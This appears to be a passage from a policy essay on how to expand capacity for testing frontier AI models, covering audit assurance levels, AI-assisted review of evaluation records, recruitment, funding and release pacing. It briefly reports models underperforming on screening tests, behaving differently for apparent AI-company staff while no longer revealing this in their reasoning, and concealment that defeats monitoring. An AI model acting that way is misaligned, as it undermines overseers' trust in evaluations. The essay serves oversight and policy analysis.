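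This is a sensible way to use scarce testers, but the developer's own tests usually determine how close a model seems to be. If those tests badly underestimate a model, it gets the lightest outside check. Reviewing the developer's methods might reveal a poor design, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such a review can't catch mistakes in how the developer ran the tests. Outsiders could reduce this problem by fully testing a few randomly chosen models that appear safe.

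### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They give their own rough estimates of the costs.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious failures in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
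| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Careless safety work; selective reporting of test results | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuously | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that also defeats the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | New methods of evasion; compromised hardware |

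The auditor relies less on the company's word at each higher level. At AAL-1, the auditor can question several versions of a model and turn off some safeguards, but largely accepts the company's account of everything else. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff in several departments and gets partial access to the model's internals. At AAL-3, the auditor can examine anything. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes the company may be cheating, so the audit adds unannounced inspections and several independent teams. AAL-4 might be suitable for checking an agreement between the United States and China.

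Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. A company might count as leading if, in the past year, it had produced a system no more than three months behind the best. This would concentrate testers on the companies most likely to create new dangers. But it would give too little attention to a company that suddenly caught up, because the rule is based on past models. AAL-1 also lets a company submit its best-behaved product for audit while using a riskier model internally.

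The cost estimates roughly agree with the earlier labour estimates. At $500,000 per person per year, the estimated cost of an AAL-1 audit would pay for about 29 to 58 staff-weeks, a range that includes the 32 staff-weeks the middle case assumed for each release across four risk areas. The cost of an AAL-2 audit would pay for at least 96 staff-weeks. One AAL-2 audit a year at each of seven companies would therefore take at least 672 staff-weeks, the amount needed to test all 21 flagship releases in the middle case. An AAL-2 audit can include tests of new models, but only those that are ready during the months the auditor is there.

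The levels save labour only if people use them to decide which companies can have a lighter audit. They also help people interpret the results. A good AAL-1 report means that a short test found nothing alarming, and a buyer or minister who knows this is less likely to mistake it for proof of safety.

### Sharing tools, tests and specialists

In 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. It handles work that most tests have in common, such as giving tasks and tools to a model, scoring the answers and keeping a record. With Inspect, a tester can run an existing test on a new model without rebuilding the supporting software, and another organisation can repeat the test.

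How much time shared software saves depends on the test. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues distinguish developing an evaluation from running it. A government institute or university could develop a set of questions that works for many models, and other testers could then use it. But testers have to work out some of the elicitation for each model, so shared software doesn't remove that labour.

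The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons, which would make the equipment available to every evaluator. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the work of deciding what counts as "safe" or "tested". Companies could then fund a lot of useful work without setting the standard their own models must meet. However, a fault in shared software could affect every tester at once, and a shared set of questions is more likely to leak into a model's training data.

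Earlier access would help testers with their most awkward scheduling problem, two launches in the same week. If one company gave access a month before its launch, the team could finish testing that model before starting the other. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis proposes that companies share models up to 30 days before release. That maximum is about as long as the 20 business days in the EU's Code, but the proposal also allows much shorter access.

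Giving testers access during training would spread their work over more time, but the company may change the model after the tests. If the model learned a dangerous skill in its last weeks of training, the earlier tests would miss it. Testers therefore have to repeat some tests on the final version, which reduces the saving.

Joint exercises can save labour if testers divide the work. The American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024. If one institute tests for biological risks and the other for hacking, each needs fewer specialists, but only one institute assesses each risk. Having both test for everything provides a second opinion but saves little labour. Either way, an inexperienced institute learns how an established one works, which may be the greatest long-term benefit.

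In a consortium, a lead auditor hires specialists from other organisations for the parts it can't do. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope and conclusions. The lead auditor couldn't directly own shares in the company being audited, but specialists with recent ties to the company could still do narrow technical work. Some former employees would therefore be available sooner than they would be under a long ban on working with their old company.

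Consortia may need to be large. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. A team of six would find that standard very hard to meet alone. A consortium could meet it by bringing in a hardware engineer for one week and a virologist for two, as long as both were free when the model was ready.

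### Using models to check models

AI can write test questions quickly, but people still have to check them. If a model drafts 1,000 biology questions in an afternoon and a specialist spends ten minutes on each, checking takes 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Questions written by an older model may also miss dangers outside its knowledge, which is where a more capable model is most likely to be dangerous.

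The total saving depends on how much of the work AI can do. If it speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the fraction of labour left is

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

If AI does half the work of an eight-staff-week evaluation four times as fast, the evaluation takes five staff-weeks instead. Across the 84 evaluations in the middle case, that would save 252 staff-weeks a year. Even faster AI could save at most one more staff-week per evaluation, because the other half of the work would still take four.

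To find out how much time AI saves, testers should measure how long tasks take with and without it. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to distrust testers' own estimates.

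The most promising use of AI is probably searching evaluation records for signs of cheating or deception. Transluce's *Governance* page lists one such tool, Docent, which helps people analyse the behaviour of AI agents.

In the invented example below, 20 of the testers' 1,000 records contain a serious problem. An AI reviewer wrongly flags 5% of the harmless records, and people read only the records it flags.

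| AI reviewer | Records people read | Serious problems found | Serious problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 90% of problems | 67 | 18 | 2 |
| Shares the tested model's blind spots and finds 50% | 59 | 10 | 10 |

Both reviewers cut the reading by more than 90%. The second misses five times as many problems as the first, but the testers would have little reason to suspect this, because it flags almost the same number of records. Reading a random 100 of the records it didn't flag would give them about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one problem it missed.

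An AI reviewer is most likely to share blind spots with a model from the same company, so testers should avoid using one of a developer's models to check another. They may have little choice if only the developer's newest model can understand what the tested model did.

The records may also become less useful. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt says newer models no longer do, so AI reviewers can't use that sign to flag the behaviour.

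### How long it takes to gain a tester

More people would help with all of this work, but how soon they could help depends on what they already know. These are rough estimates, based partly on the experience specified in UK AISI's job adverts and the EU's Code.

| Recruit | Still needs to learn or do | Time until qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator from another testing organisation | New tools and security rules | 1–2 months, with no gain for the field |
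| Machine-learning engineer | Evaluation methods and the basics of one risk | 3–6 months |
| Penetration tester with a year's experience | How to elicit and judge a model's abilities | 6–12 months |
| Virologist with a doctorate | Evaluation design and, for some government posts, vetting | 9–18 months |
| Science graduate | A doctorate or about three years' relevant work, then training in evaluation | 4–7 years |

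A person who can do part of an evaluation may need several more years before they can lead one, but organisations can add engineers and hacking specialists quickly enough to help with next year's models.

Academics could also start quickly under a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which would let them do limited technical work before they are accredited. The pool of academics has shrunk because nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight to the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Hiring students before they graduate would reach some of them before AI companies do.

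Supervising students takes up specialists' time, which delays any gain in testing capacity. Suppose a student produces nothing usable for the first 12 weeks and needs three hours of a specialist's time each week, or 36 hours in total. The student then does eight useful hours a week and needs two hours of supervision, for a net gain of six. The arrangement breaks even 18 weeks after the student starts. A small organisation could probably supervise only two or three students at a time.

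Governments can offer access to classified knowledge, but their hiring can be very slow. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganised. These jobs didn't involve testing frontier models, but the case shows that posts can stay empty after they are authorised.

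CAISSI also has little money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. That would pay for 20 people at $500,000 each. Government staff usually cost less, so the centre could afford more people, but it still lacks a permanent leader, which may make recruiting harder.

Governments could hire some staff faster by requiring security clearance for fewer people. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that much of the work of developing biology tests needs no clearance, because the tests can measure harmless skills such as finding mistakes in a laboratory method. Scientists without clearance could start on those tests while a smaller team handled classified material.

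### Money and legal protection

Pooled funding could make testing a more secure career. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimated in 2025 would be $10 million to $50 million per company. Six companies would provide $60 million to $300 million a year, enough for 120 to 600 people at $500,000 each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and would choose and pay the assessors, who would have to rotate between companies.

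METR's experience suggests that money wouldn't fill all those jobs quickly. A fund's main advantage may be that testers could criticise a developer without risking their next contract. They would still depend on the developer for access, unless companies that paid into the fund also had to admit the testers it chose. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one independent body to handle both funding and accreditation.

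Legal protection would bring in people who have the skills to test models but fear the consequences. A researcher who tries to make a public model produce dangerous instructions may lose her account or face legal action for breaking the company's terms. Brundage and colleagues want "safe harbours" that protect researchers who test in good faith, report problems responsibly and don't misuse what they find. Companies could offer this protection now by publishing permission to test and promising not to retaliate.

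A company could sue an auditor whose critical report causes its share price to fall. Auditors have far less money than the companies they check, so they may sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Protection from such lawsuits would make more of them willing to take that work. But if the law protects a careless auditor, and also protects the developer because it had an audit, nobody may have to pay for the harm. Brundage and colleagues would therefore grant protection only to those who follow good practice.

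### Accrediting testers and checking their work

Accreditation would help developers and regulators trust unfamiliar testers. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with specialist endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and alignment. A virologist could earn the biosecurity endorsement without also qualifying in cybersecurity. Organisations would get accreditation based on their staff's qualifications and their systems for checking quality.

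Accreditation adds few testers at first, because an exam doesn't teach the subjects testers need to know, such as virology. It may reduce the number if experienced people have to stop work to qualify. Later, it helps by showing students what to learn and by making companies less worried that a new organisation will do poor work. Grants and competitions, which Soder and Oueslati also proposed, would give new organisations some income while they build a reputation.

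Testers also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American financial auditors. It would accredit AI auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those that do it badly. Government would approve its standards, but as a nonprofit it could pay more than government salaries. Several governments might appoint its board members, which would make other countries more willing to accept the results.

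In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a different kind of body, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Companies would submit models to it for testing, voluntarily at first. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, submission would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective.

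The two proposals would affect capacity differently. A body like Hassabis's would need its own testers or contractors, so it would compete with METR and SecureBio for staff. It would also hold unreleased models from every leading company, and the Council on Foreign Relations article warns that this would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. An overseer of auditors would need fewer people, but they must be senior enough to judge other experts. If it repeated one audit in ten to check the result, it would add about 10% to the demand for audit work.

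Political control is another concern. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under the White House. Independence would help maintain public trust and retain specialists, because few good scientists want to work where officials can bury their findings.

Setting up any of these bodies would probably take at least a year or two. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors and insurers to fund public reports, at least quarterly, on how much audit capacity exists and how good it is. The reports would be cheap and would help governments avoid requiring more audits than auditors can do.

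### Making releases wait for testers

If testers can't keep up with releases, companies could slow the releases. The EU's Code requires less testing from a company when testers are scarce. A pacing rule would instead make the company wait for a tester before releasing its model. Because a shortage would delay its product, the company would have a strong reason to offer testers more pay, better access and earlier notice.

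The cost depends on how many teams there are. With *n* teams in one risk area and an average of *a* models under test, another of Erlang's formulas gives the share of releases that have to wait:

*C* = *W* / (1 + *a* + … + *a*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)! + *W*), where *W* = (*a*ⁿ/*n*!) × *n*/(*n* − *a*)

If every test takes *t* weeks, the average wait is roughly ½ × *C* × *t*/(*n* − *a*). For four-week tests, *a* is again about 1.6.

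| Teams in one risk area | Releases missed if companies don't wait | Releases delayed if they do | Average wait for a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | Nearly all | Grows without limit |
| 2 | 33% | 72% | Just under 4 weeks |
| 3 | 15% | 28% | About 3 days |
| 4 | 6% | 9% | Less than a day |

One team can test only 13 models a year, so with 21 releases a year the queue would keep growing. Two teams could test every model, but the average release would wait almost a month before its four weeks of testing began. A third team would cut that wait to about three days. Pacing would therefore delay releases much less if governments and donors also paid for more testers.

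The middle case for biology had the equivalent of three teams, so the average wait would be short in an ordinary year. If a laboratory trial occupied two of those teams, the queue would grow until the trial ended. A pacing rule would need some staff who could not be reassigned to other projects. A burst of launches could also make delays much longer than these averages.

Opponents worry that if developers have to wait for testing, they will end up needing permission to release their models. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June 2026 by a former White House staff member, argues that a supposedly voluntary American testing programme had already become a licensing system. The government had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and it then reportedly asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies. Nobody, including the officials who gave approval,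 knew what a developer had to do to get it. The newsletter predicts that the government will keep refusing approval until it has a safety standard.

This is a strong objection to an open-ended delay, but a weaker one to a rule that lets a company release its model once testers have had it for 20 business days, whatever they find. But a rule that ignored the findings would be odd. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Someone would eventually have to decide which findings justify a longer delay, and the rule would then become a form of licensing.

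Delay also harms people outside the AI companies. Customers wait for better products, and security teams wait for models that could help them fix software before attackers find its flaws. A foreign developer that doesn't follow the rule could gain an advantage during each delay. Bogen co-wrote a paper that warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies from new competitors. Pacing could create such a moat if OpenAI and Google booked testers a year ahead and a small company couldn't get a date.

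An independent scheduler could give testing dates to the riskiest models first and reserve a few for small developers. To keep companies from waiting indefinitely, a company still in the queue after, say, 60 days could release its model to a small group of customers with its strongest safeguards on. With three testing teams, few companies would wait that long, and the cases where they did would show where another team was needed.

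Pacing would still miss a dangerous model that the company uses only internally. It could also encourage companies to make large changes through small updates that don't count as releases. A rule that covered internal use and important updates would close both gaps, but it would add many more models to the testing queue.

### The methods compared

The figures for gains below come from the worked examples above. The delays are estimates of how long each method would take to start helping.

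| Method | Gain | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening tests | About 60% less labour | Weeks | Misses models that underperform on the screen |
| Reusing results | Avoids most of an evaluation | Weeks | Misses dangers from new tools or settings |
| Accepting other countries' results | One evaluation serves several countries | 1–3 years | Spreads one tester's mistakes |
| Matching depth to risk, including assurance levels | More time for the riskiest companies and models | Months | Gives too little attention to a company that suddenly catches up |
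| Shared software and tests | Less set-up work | Weeks to months | Spreads faults and makes leaks more likely |
| AI review of records | Over 90% less reading | Months | Reviewer may share the tested model's blind spots |
| Earlier access | Fewer clashes between launches | Weeks, if companies agree | Model may change after the test |
| Joint exercises | Divided work, or a second opinion | Months | Hard to get both benefits at once |
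| Consortia | Better use of rare specialists | Months | Specialists may be busy when the model is ready |
| Accreditation and an oversight board | More trust in new testers | 1–2 years or more | Uses experts' time before it adds any |
| Supervised academics | Extra help with limited tasks | 4–5 months | Takes specialists' time at first |
| Legal protection | More willing testers | Weeks by company policy; a year or more by law | May leave nobody liable for harm |
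| Pooled funding | Pay for 120 to 600 people | About a year | Can't quickly buy experience |
| Government hiring | Testers with access to classified knowledge | 6–18 months | Posts may stay empty |
| Pacing releases | A test for every release | Months by agreement; longer by law | Delays useful models and misses internal use |
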